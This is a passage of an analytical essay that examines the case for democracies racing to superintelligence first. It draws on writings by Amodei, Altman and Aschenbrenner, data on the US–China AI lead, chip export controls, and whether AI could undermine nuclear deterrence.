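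One of his models for governing AI is ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The American government set it up in 1998 and stopped supervising it in 2016, and the system has worked much as before, so a leading country can establish rules that outlast its control. But most governments had little reason to object to ICANN's rules, because ICANN does not control what people may read online. China censors its internet while using the same system of addresses as everyone else. A dictatorship would have strong reason to object to rules that restrained its use of AI.

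OpenAI repeated much of Altman's argument in its March 2025 proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan. The company warned that DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work, arguing that Chinese developers would use it anyway. Like Altman, OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead, but did not argue that a lead would become permanent.

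### Amodei and Pottinger

Amodei and Pottinger (2025) published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the *Wall Street Journal* on 6 January, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration. They told his administration that it had a chance to establish a "historic advantage". They thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2027 and would be able to complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing new weapons.

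Amodei and Pottinger argue that the country that made the most progress over the following four years would be much better placed for decades afterwards, because gains in AI are likely to compound. A country could have this advantage without being able to dictate terms to its rivals, and could eventually lose it.

Much of the column is about keeping chips from China. Chinese companies were using shell companies to set up datacentres in countries that could still import American chips, and Amodei and Pottinger wanted to close this route. They proposed that countries China might use this way should get American chips only if they met security standards that inspectors could verify and promised not to help Chinese AI. The largest datacentres would stay in the United States and its closest partners. They argued that these countries would not simply buy Chinese chips instead, because Huawei's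 were much worse and China could hardly make enough for itself.

They also quoted the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, who thought the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in making high-end chips. If American superiority depended only on this delay, it would end when Chinese factories caught up, perhaps in the late 2030s. To stay ahead longer, the United States would have to use those years to gain an advantage that China could not later match by building better factories. Their claim that gains compound is meant to explain how this could happen, but they only assert it in a short newspaper column.

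### One superpower or two

Amodei returned to the subject later in January in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models at lower cost, which led many people to ask whether the export controls were working. Amodei argued that the controls had become even more important, because the balance of power would depend on whether China could get millions of chips.

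If it can, he expects a *bipolar* world in which both countries have powerful AI, though the two may not be evenly matched. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his argument that China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses of AI. Combined with its larger industrial base, this might give China a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything".

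If China cannot get the chips, Amodei expects that only the United States and its allies will have such models, at least for a time. He calls this a *unipolar* world and says it is unclear whether it would last. In the passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he sees "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. *Machines of Loving Grace* had not explained how a lead could last.

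Amodei's two scenarios are hard to reconcile. In the bipolar world, equally good AI doesn't produce equal power, because factories matter as well. But factories would also matter in the unipolar world, and China would still have more of them, so the American lead in AI would have to be large enough to make up the difference. Amodei could reply that powerful AI would design robots and automate American industry, but companies would still need time to build the robots and the factories. If China caught up in AI within a year or two, they might not have finished.

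404 Media's reporter would rather have an American AI dystopia than a Chinese one, but objects that these are not the only choices. The same objection applies to Altman's "no third option". Governments could also limit the technology together, or several countries could have it without any of them dominating. These alternatives might be bad, but the executives have to show that they are, rather than leave them out by presenting a choice between two leaders.

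### The coalition of 2026

Amodei had revised the plan considerably by June 2026, when he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He still expected AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power. He suggested that in a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. A nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A month earlier, his company had hoped for a much shorter lead of 12 to 24 months.

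The largest change is that members must now restrain their own governments. In 2024 a country could earn a share of the benefits by supporting the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Under the 2026 plan it must also reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones Amodei proposes for the United States. Courts and legislatures would have to oversee autonomous weapons, and governments could not use fully autonomous ones at home. Anyone facing action by the state would have the right to use AI at least as capable as the government's.

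The members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would make their safety rules compatible, help one another manage job losses, and use AI for their common defence.

The United States, which is supposed to lead the coalition, might not qualify until it changes its own laws. Amodei explains that the American government can now legally buy the data that people share with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He wants Congress to close this loophole, which AI will otherwise make far more dangerous.

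Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a member met the conditions, or what would happen to one that stopped meeting them. He says each nation would retain "full authority over its own affairs", which is compatible with having conditions, since states often accept limits by treaty and can usually withdraw. But the conditions would be hard to enforce against a powerful member. The coalition could expel Portugal and carry on, but if it expelled the United States, it would lose most of its best AI models and the designers of most of its chips.

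The revised bargain is easier for a one-party state to accept in one respect, because its conditions concern how a government uses AI, and Amodei does not list free elections among them. He would welcome "less naturally aligned" countries that met the coalition's standards, so a ruling party might join without first giving up power. But it would have to give up the tools that Amodei thinks could make its power permanent, and those might be what a nervous government is least willing to give up.

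Amodei no longer writes of a durable advantage for democracies or of an eternal 1991. Ideally, he says, the whole world would join the coalition. If it doesn't, the democracies would at least be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the governments that remained committed to repression. This aim is more modest and more plausible, but the coalition could never safely stop competing, because nothing in the plan would keep a contained rival from catching up later.

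### Pax Silica and other coalitions

Pax Silica is the existing coalition closest to the one Amodei proposes. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and datacentres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration.

Pax Silica covers the first part of the entente strategy but little of the rest. Its members have not promised to defend one another against AI attacks or to refrain from using AI against their own citizens. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both autocratic monarchies, joined in January 2026. They have plenty of energy and capital, which matter more to a supply chain than whether a member is a democracy. Washington admitted both within weeks without asking them to limit repression, whereas Amodei would begin with democracies and admit other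 countries if they accepted such limits.

The Trump administration has also been less consistent about denying chips to China than Amodei would like. The same week it launched Pax Silica, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a far more powerful chip than the company could previously sell there.

CoCom is a more encouraging precedent in some ways. It lasted for more than forty years, so democracies can evidently keep technology from a rival for decades as long as they agree on the threat. But companies could evade its controls. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba put its own profits ahead of the alliance and secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Companies in Amodei's coalition would have the same temptation, with much more money at stake.

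Anthropic expects success to help hold such a coalition together. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, a commanding lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, more countries join, and the larger market and the talent it attracts extend the lead. The advantage could then last for political reasons, even if AI were only moderately good at improving itself. But countries have often banded together against the strongest power instead of joining it, especially when they feared depending on it. In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) want the United States to build coalitions on AI, but they describe the existing alliances as fraying.

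### Who profits from the argument

The executives have an obvious interest in this argument. Altman asked for government help to build infrastructure that OpenAI needs, and the company later asked for favourable copyright rules. Anthropic wants controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* presents Altman's column as a plea to let the industry regulate itself. When Amodei appeared in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, his host raised the cynical view that Anthropic's talk of its mission was just marketing. Any AI company that dislikes a regulation can also use the argument to say that delay would help China.

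The executives' financial interest in the argument does not make it wrong. Nvidia's chief executive opposes many of the controls that Amodei supports, and his company would profit from selling more chips to China, so financial interest cannot settle which of them is right.

The executives' interest in the argument gives readers a reason to discount the claims they have to take on trust. Outsiders can count chips and read export rules, but they find it much harder to check how soon powerful AI will arrive or how much it will speed up the research that improves it. For those claims, which matter most to whether a lead would last, they depend partly on what executives say about their own laboratories. Support from people outside the companies helps a little, but some of them also have an interest. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, was an early investor in Anthropic.

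Anthropic gave up some sales in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered in places such as China. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier company had done the same. This is only moderately good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, since some of those customers might have distilled its models and competed with it.

Amodei's proposals for regulation are better evidence that he is not using China merely as an excuse to avoid it. In June 2026 he asked for binding tests of frontier models and for a government power to block releases, including Anthropic's own. In September he called for slower progress, provided China did not pull ahead. A cynic could still answer that a company as large as Anthropic can afford tests that would ruin a smaller one.

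The executives' interest may matter most when the question is who should own the technology. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge of superintelligence, partly because he did not trust chief executives with it. Amodei says neither governments nor companies can safely have full control, and he proposes checks on both. But his plan and Altman's both leave the companies in private hands. A reader could accept everything Amodei and Altman say about China and still prefer government control.

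## The argument set out premise by premise

Whether governments or companies own the technology, the case for reaching superintelligence first depends on the same steps. None of its advocates writes them all out in order. In full, the argument is:

1. Democracies can gain a sufficient lead in AI and hold it.
2. The lead will give them decisive power over their rivals.
3. They can make that power last.
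4. They will stay in control of their own AI.
5. The winning coalition will stay free.
6. The available alternatives are worse.

Therefore democracies should try to reach superintelligence first, and if they succeed, they will keep the world free.

Premises 1 to 5 are predictions about what would happen if democracies tried to reach superintelligence first. Premise 6 compares this with everything else they might do. Without that comparison, the premises don't support any conclusion about what democracies should do, because a plan with a poor chance of success may still be the best one available.

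Advocates write mostly about the lead and the power it would bring. Amodei also takes the danger to freedom within democracies seriously. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but can be attacked by. Advocates discuss the alternatives much less. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty in one paragraph and calls a healthy democratic lead the main and "perhaps the only" hope.

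### Three conclusions

The most modest conclusion is that democracies should avoid defeat. To do that, they must stay close enough to China that it cannot overpower them, but they don't need decisive power of their own or power that lasts longer than China's. The case for this conclusion depends on whether a Chinese lead would be decisive, so anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence has less reason to fear coming second. Democracies would still have to control their own AI, because being overpowered by it would also be a defeat.

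Amodei sometimes argues only for preventing authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. He describes this as the goal in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and says those countries should share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI. He thinks China's larger industry could give it the upper hand if both sides had equal AI, so even a defensive policy might need some lead. The policy would also have to continue for as long as a hostile rival existed, but unlike dominance, avoiding defeat is a goal two countries can both achieve for decades.

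A more ambitious conclusion is that democracies should shape the transition, meaning the years in which powerful AI arrives and countries settle the rules for it. This does require a lead, as well as enough power to make rivals accept terms they dislike, though that may be much less than the power to dictate to a nuclear-armed state. The lead has to last only through the transition, and the coalition has to stay free at least that long.

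Anthropic argues mainly for this conclusion. In the better of its two scenarios, American laboratories release models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Anthropic hopes this will preserve a democratic order through the transition, but makes no promise about the following century.

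The most ambitious conclusion, that winning would secure a free world indefinitely, needs all six premises in their strongest forms. The coalition's power must survive every later invention and change of government. Its members must stay in control of each new generation of AI and stay free for as long as they are dominant. The longer their power lasts, the more time they have to misuse it or lose control of their AI, so strengthening premise 3 makes premises 4 and 5 harder to satisfy.

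Much of what people say in this debate supports only the modest conclusion. For example, the Communist Party's treatment of the Uyghurs is a good reason not to let it dominate the world, but it gives us no reason to think that beating the Party once would secure a free future permanently.

### What the main texts promise

The texts differ in how long they expect the advantage to last, and they differ even more about what would happen to China's government.

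| Text | How long the advantage lasts | By what means | What becomes of China's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (June 2024) | Long enough for freedom to survive "for the next century and beyond" | A lead of about two years, military dominance, then a deal backed by American power | It stays in power, with a guarantee of noninterference |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Perhaps only temporarily at first; at best, an "eternal 1991" | Military superiority and shared benefits | It gives up competing, and free information may gradually weaken it |
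| Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) | At least temporarily, and possibly for a long time | Chip controls, then AI that helps build better AI | It lacks military dominance but shares in AI's other benefits |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | No period given, but the leader may be hard to catch | Withholding chips, arming democracies, AI that builds its successors | Democracies contain it and limit its use of AI for repression |
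| Anthropic, *2028* (May 2026) | A lead of 12 to 24 months that keeps growing, in a contest with no finish line | Chip controls, action against distillation, exports of American AI | It stays in power and negotiates from a weaker position |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) | No period given | A growing coalition that shares chips and denies them to others | It accepts limits on repression and joins, or the coalition contains it |

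The deal that Aschenbrenner proposes offering China in Situational Awareness fits badly with his fear of permanent dictatorship. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. But a dictator's lie detectors and robot police are internal affairs, so the promise would seem to protect them. The deal might leave everyone in China, about a sixth of humanity, under a dictatorship that never ended. The United States could share medicines and keep the underlying technology to itself, but China might later build its own. To prevent that, the United States would have to interfere by inspecting Chinese datacentres and forbidding certain uses of them.

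Amodei is more willing to interfere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. He also wants an international taboo on AI-enabled totalitarianism, and would treat some cases of mass surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. He then raises, without clearly adopting, the stronger position that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

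"A free world" can mean that today's free countries stay free, or that everyone becomes free. Aschenbrenner's deal aims at the first. The second would require the Chinese government to change profoundly, and if it expected that, it would have more reason to resist while it still could.

### Illustration: multiplying the premises

Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracies have a 70 percent chance of gaining and holding a sufficient lead. If they do, there is a 60 percent chance that it gives them decisive power, and if it does, a 40 percent chance that they can make the power last. Given all that, suppose they have an 80 percent chance of staying in control of their AI, and then a 70 percent chance of staying free. The chance that premises 1 to 5 all hold is

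0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent. An optimist who gives each premise 90 percent gets 59 percent. Someone who wants only to shape the transition can leave out the 40 percent for lasting power, which raises the first result to about 24 percent if the other numbers stay the same.

The probabilities might not stay the same, because the premises affect one another. A fast intelligence explosion makes it more likely that a short lead is decisive and that the leader keeps pulling away. But it also leaves less time to find out whether the AI is safe, so anyone who raises the 60 and the 40 percent for this reason should lower the 80. Rivals will also react, so a lead may be harder to hold the more decisive it looks. In a note to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a limited window before the leader has "irreversibly pulled away", and therefore a strong incentive to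 disable the other side's datacentres before that happens.

A 9 percent chance of success could be excellent or terrible, depending on what other policies offer and what happens if the plan fails. If the lead doesn't last, the world may return to ordinary rivalry, in which people can still try something else, whereas they may not get another chance if the leader loses control of its AI.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing gives a 9 percent chance of lasting freedom and a 20 percent chance of an irreversible disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship or loss of control. In the other 71 percent of cases, the future stays open. A negotiated slowdown gives a 5 percent chance of lasting freedom and a 10 percent chance of disaster, and leaves the future open in 85 percent of cases. If lasting freedom counts as 1, disaster as 0 and an open future as one half, racing scores 0.09 +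 0.355 = 0.445 and the slowdown scores 0.05 + 0.425 = 0.475. The slowdown is slightly better, although it is only about half as likely to achieve lasting freedom.

The result depends on how much an open future is worth, so people who agree about all the probabilities could still disagree about whether to race. With these numbers, racing is the better policy only if an open future is worth less than about 29 percent of lasting freedom. People who think a world of rival powers with superintelligence would almost certainly end in war or tyranny will set the value below that, while those who think such a world could avoid catastrophe, as the world has with nuclear weapons since 1945, will set it higher.

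### Illustration: what "indefinitely" demands

If a political order has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving a millennium. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, those chances rise to 90 percent and 37 percent. Reducing the risk to a tenth makes the order last about ten times as long on average, but not forever.

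An order has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if its yearly risk of collapse falls towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 99/(99 + *n*), which is 9 percent after a thousand years and 1 percent after ten thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the order has about a 13 percent chance of lasting for ever. Most of the danger in that case comes early, so an order that survives its first few centuries will probably never collapse.

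A collapse that people can reverse is much less serious than a permanent one. France is on its fifth republic, after two empires, a restored monarchy and the Vichy regime, and it is a free country today. The yearly risk that matters is therefore that of a failure nobody can undo. Such failures have been rare, but if Aschenbrenner is right about robot police, a single lapse into dictatorship could be permanent. A free order would then have to avoid every lapse, including those that begin at home.

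A dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of a successful coup each year is also very unlikely to last a millennium, so anyone who fears a permanent dictatorship needs to explain why that risk would fall towards zero.

### The longtermist step

Longtermists could think even a small chance of securing a free world indefinitely is worth a great deal of effort. Their reasoning goes back to *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom (2003) pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable part of the universe. Each year of delay in developing it therefore prevents many good lives. Still, Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should try to maximize the probability that people eventually settle the universe, rather than how soon they do it.

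Suppose people could live well for another billion years, each equally valuable. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Raising the probability of such a future by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years. A ten-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it made the future even slightly more likely to go well.

A dictatorship could settle the universe too, so Bostrom's paper alone doesn't give a reason to prefer a free world. The argument about democracies depends on a broader idea of what people could lose. As *Astronomical waste* explains on the EA Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, many writers now use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from a failed or flawed expansion instead of a late one. Expansion through the galaxy under a permanent tyranny would be flawed in this sense. The political argument is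 about what writers on the forum call "where we end up", as opposed to "how fast we get there".

On Bostrom's reasoning, speed has almost no value unless it makes a good outcome more likely. Reaching superintelligence two years sooner could be very valuable if it meant that a democracy got there before a dictatorship, but a terrible mistake if the hurry made loss of control one percentage point more likely. Democracies could also gain a lead by slowing their rivals down instead of going faster themselves. Amodei's September 2026 call for slower progress fits Bostrom's reasoning better than an all-out race does.

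This arithmetic assumes that the lives of people who may never exist count as much as the lives of people alive now, which not everyone accepts. Someone who cares mainly about the living will think delay is much worse, because around 60 million people die every year and powerful AI might save some of them. That is a reason to hurry, but one unrelated to China or the distant future.

The executives do not take the longtermist step themselves. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers only the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and he deliberately avoids subjects such as space exploration because he thinks they make people take his claims less seriously. Altman's column does not calculate the value of a distant future either. Aschenbrenner, who is not an executive, comes closer when he writes about the long arc of history, but he doesn't weigh future lives.

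When these writers speak of permanence, they usually mean permanent defeat. Aschenbrenner writes that a country months behind might be "permanently left behind", and Amodei warns of potentially permanent forms of repression. A longtermist who accepts these warnings has a strong reason to avoid defeat, even if they don't believe that victory would last. Preventing permanent tyranny keeps open the chance of a good future, even if later generations have to prevent it again.

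At the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests that humanity was already tending towards democracy and Enlightenment values, and that AI offers a chance to get there "more quickly". If so, a democratic victory would mainly make the world free sooner, which matters very little by Bostrom's reckoning. But earlier in the essay, Amodei doubts that liberal democracy is likely to triumph. If that doubt is justified, the outcome of the race could matter enormously.

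## How large a lead would be decisive, and how large the lead is

Winning the race matters only if the winner is far enough ahead to dictate terms. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years could be decisive in war, or a few months if AI research speeds up very suddenly. Amodei imagined a country three years behind as medieval swordsmen facing Marines.

The military value of a lead in AI depends on how much AI would speed up military technology. If it produced a century of progress in less than a decade, as Aschenbrenner suggests, that would mean at least ten years' progress every year. He thinks a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology explains the American-led coalition's victory over Iraq in 1991. At ten years' progress a year, a country two or three years ahead in AI would gain the same lead. His figures are therefore consistent, but they depend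 heavily on the pace of progress.

| Military progress in one calendar year | AI lead that opens a 20-year gap in weapons | AI lead that opens a 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (no speed-up) | 20 years | 30 years |
| 3 years | About 7 years | 10 years |
| 10 years (roughly Aschenbrenner's forecast) | 2 years | 3 years |
| 40 years | 6 months | 9 months |

People who agree about the size of the American lead in AI can still disagree about whether it is decisive, because that depends on how much progress speeds up. Without any speed-up, even a five-year lead would make little difference on the battlefield. If each year brought forty years' worth of progress, the United States might already be far enough ahead.

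### How far ahead American models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag on a given day, its researchers work out how long ago the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. The gap was never shorter than four months and peaked at fourteen months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

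In May 2026 Epoch AI published a similar comparison between *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and *closed* models, which stay on their developers' computers. It found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

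The average difference between the best open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. The estimated gap is therefore four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

Two government bodies have looked more closely at hacking, which has military uses. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On narrow tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In longer exercises, where a model must work through a simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI had tested earlier.

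CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its successor GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. This gives no sign that China was about to close the gap, though it doesn't show that the gap had widened again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

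None of these measurements shows a lead close to the two years that Aschenbrenner wants. At the recent rate of progress, a two-year lead would be 28 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Even the low end of Anthropic's target for 2028, a 12-month lead, is larger than the United States' current lead by most of these measurements.

### Why open models are an imperfect guide

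Epoch can use open models as a stand-in for Chinese ones because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. But Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and a Chinese company or the Chinese army could have a stronger one that nobody outside has tested. American companies also hold models back. Anthropic at first let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed governments in April 2026. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, so a comparison of public models may miss either country's best.

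Test results can also make open models look better than they are, because their developers seem to work harder at raising scores on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. It concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's estimate of four months, the true gap is closer to eight months. However, people who run private tests often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions from the developers. If those servers run the models badly, the private tests will exaggerate the gap.

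Test scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run, although millions of copies are central to both Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) suggest measuring this capacity directly, as the rate at which a country's computers can produce AI output of a given quality. They roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million chips devoted to AI. They also suggest measuring how quickly a government could turn its country's computers to national purposes in an emergency. China might do well on that measure, but its shortage of chips means the lag in months probably understates the American advantage.

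### Chips, distillation and theft

The United States has a much larger lead in chips than in models. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. China also has trouble making enough of the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need.

So far, this large advantage in chips has produced only a small lead in models. In the data behind its comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored 147. Four months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145 with less than a hundredth as much training computation. Epoch calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than other American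 companies. But Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is about sixteen times the figure for Kimi, and GPT-5 scored only five points higher than Kimi.

These numbers don't show that the export controls failed. Without them, China might have caught up or gone ahead, and Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to the American lead. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because the leader has already found out what works. But the numbers make it harder to believe that a country can extend its lead to two years just by getting more chips.

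The Trump administration has set terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the earlier rules. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered export applications case by case. Nvidia can sell China at most half as many H200s as it sells in the United States, an independent laboratory must test the chips before export, and the US government takes 25 percent. The number of H200s that reach China also depends on Beijing, which at first discouraged companies from buying them because it wants a Chinese industry that does not rely on Nvidia.

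Amodei wants Congress to tighten export controls and supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, which were still pending in June 2026. OVERWATCH would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Neither bill would stop smuggling by itself. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas described a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

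Chinese companies can also make up for a shortage of chips by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company that sells access to its best model lets rivals learn from it, which can shorten its lead, but keeping the model to itself would lose the income that pays for more chips. Distillation is less useful for overtaking the leader, because a model trained on a stronger model's outputs mainly learns what the stronger model can already do.

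Theft could reduce the lead much more suddenly, as Aschenbrenner warned. A thief would need to breach only the least secure laboratory with a leading model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a lead of a few years could do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition had at most about the same number of troops, tanks and guns. Attackers usually want three to five times as many soldiers as defenders who have had time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures in Situational Awareness, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits guided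 weapons, better sensors and tank sights, better aircraft and early stealth technology. Iraq could understand all of these technologies, and he concludes that a lead can be decisive without anything more exotic.

The 100 hours of ground fighting came after 38 days of bombing. Before that, the coalition had spent more than five months assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia, where Iraq left them largely undisturbed. Estimates of the Iraqi dead also vary widely. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone could not explain such a one-sided result. Iraqi troops had prepared their positions badly and often failed to warn one another of an attack, and the coalition's better-trained troops could exploit these mistakes. He thought the coalition would have lost many more people against a more skilful enemy with the same weapons. If Biddle is right, a 20-year lead in technology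 might not have the same effect on an army that makes fewer mistakes.

The victory also achieved less than the argument about superintelligence requires. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. Twelve years later, in 2003, the United States overthrew him quickly but then spent years fighting an insurgency. Most importantly, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If Saddam had been able to destroy New York, the coalition might have been much more cautious about fighting him.

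### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A country has a secure *second strike* if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacked its arsenal. Aschenbrenner suggests several ways superintelligence could overcome this. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also mentions the possibility of disabling all the weapons remotely, but doesn't explain how.

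The danger to submarines is the easiest to picture. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, the technology for finding it would be fifty years ahead of what planners now expect by the time it retires.

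A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors can detect very small disturbances, but today's must be kept extremely cold. If AI helped scientists discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, navies could spread these sensors over much larger areas. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. They assume a tenfold speed-up, which is roughly the pace Aschenbrenner expects for military technology as a whole.

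*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, offers several views of how AGI would affect deterrence. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, thinks it would leave the nuclear balance largely intact. His best example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive an invasion by a determined great power. Now its own nuclear weapons protect it, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up, despite an enormous advantage in warheads, soldiers and wealth.

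Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher, even if it is much weaker. If so, a country could use AI to multiply its economy and army and still be unable to dictate terms to China.

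To escape the auction, a country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop almost all of them after launch. Fearon thinks a disarming attack would involve thousands of steps, nearly all of which would have to go right. Suppose a country hides its weapons in 300 places, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying the weapons in each place. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9 percent chance for each place, that rises to 74 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.98 percent for each place.

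A superintelligence might build weapons that good, but its owner would also have to know they were that good. Airlines trust their aircraft because they have flown them many millions of times. Nobody could rehearse an attack on another country's nuclear forces, and a single hidden fault might leave dozens of targets intact. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligent AI would run far better simulations than people can. Fearon replies that simulations rest on assumptions, and that without real results it would be hard to tell whether the AI's simulations were better or just more misleading.

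The defender could also make its weapons harder to find by building decoys, moving the weapons at random and flying its bombers more often. Fearon draws on work by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that no computer, however good, could reliably combine the data from so many sensors to find every weapon. If the oceans became too easy to search, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put some in Lake Baikal.

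Missile defence has to be nearly perfect to be useful against nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. If the same proportion of 300 nuclear warheads got through, three would explode. Iran attacked again that October, with about 180 ballistic missiles and less warning, and dozens landed. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to overwhelm such attacks with interceptors, but the attacker could add more decoys and missiles that change course in flight. Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle small bombs across a border, as people smuggle drugs.

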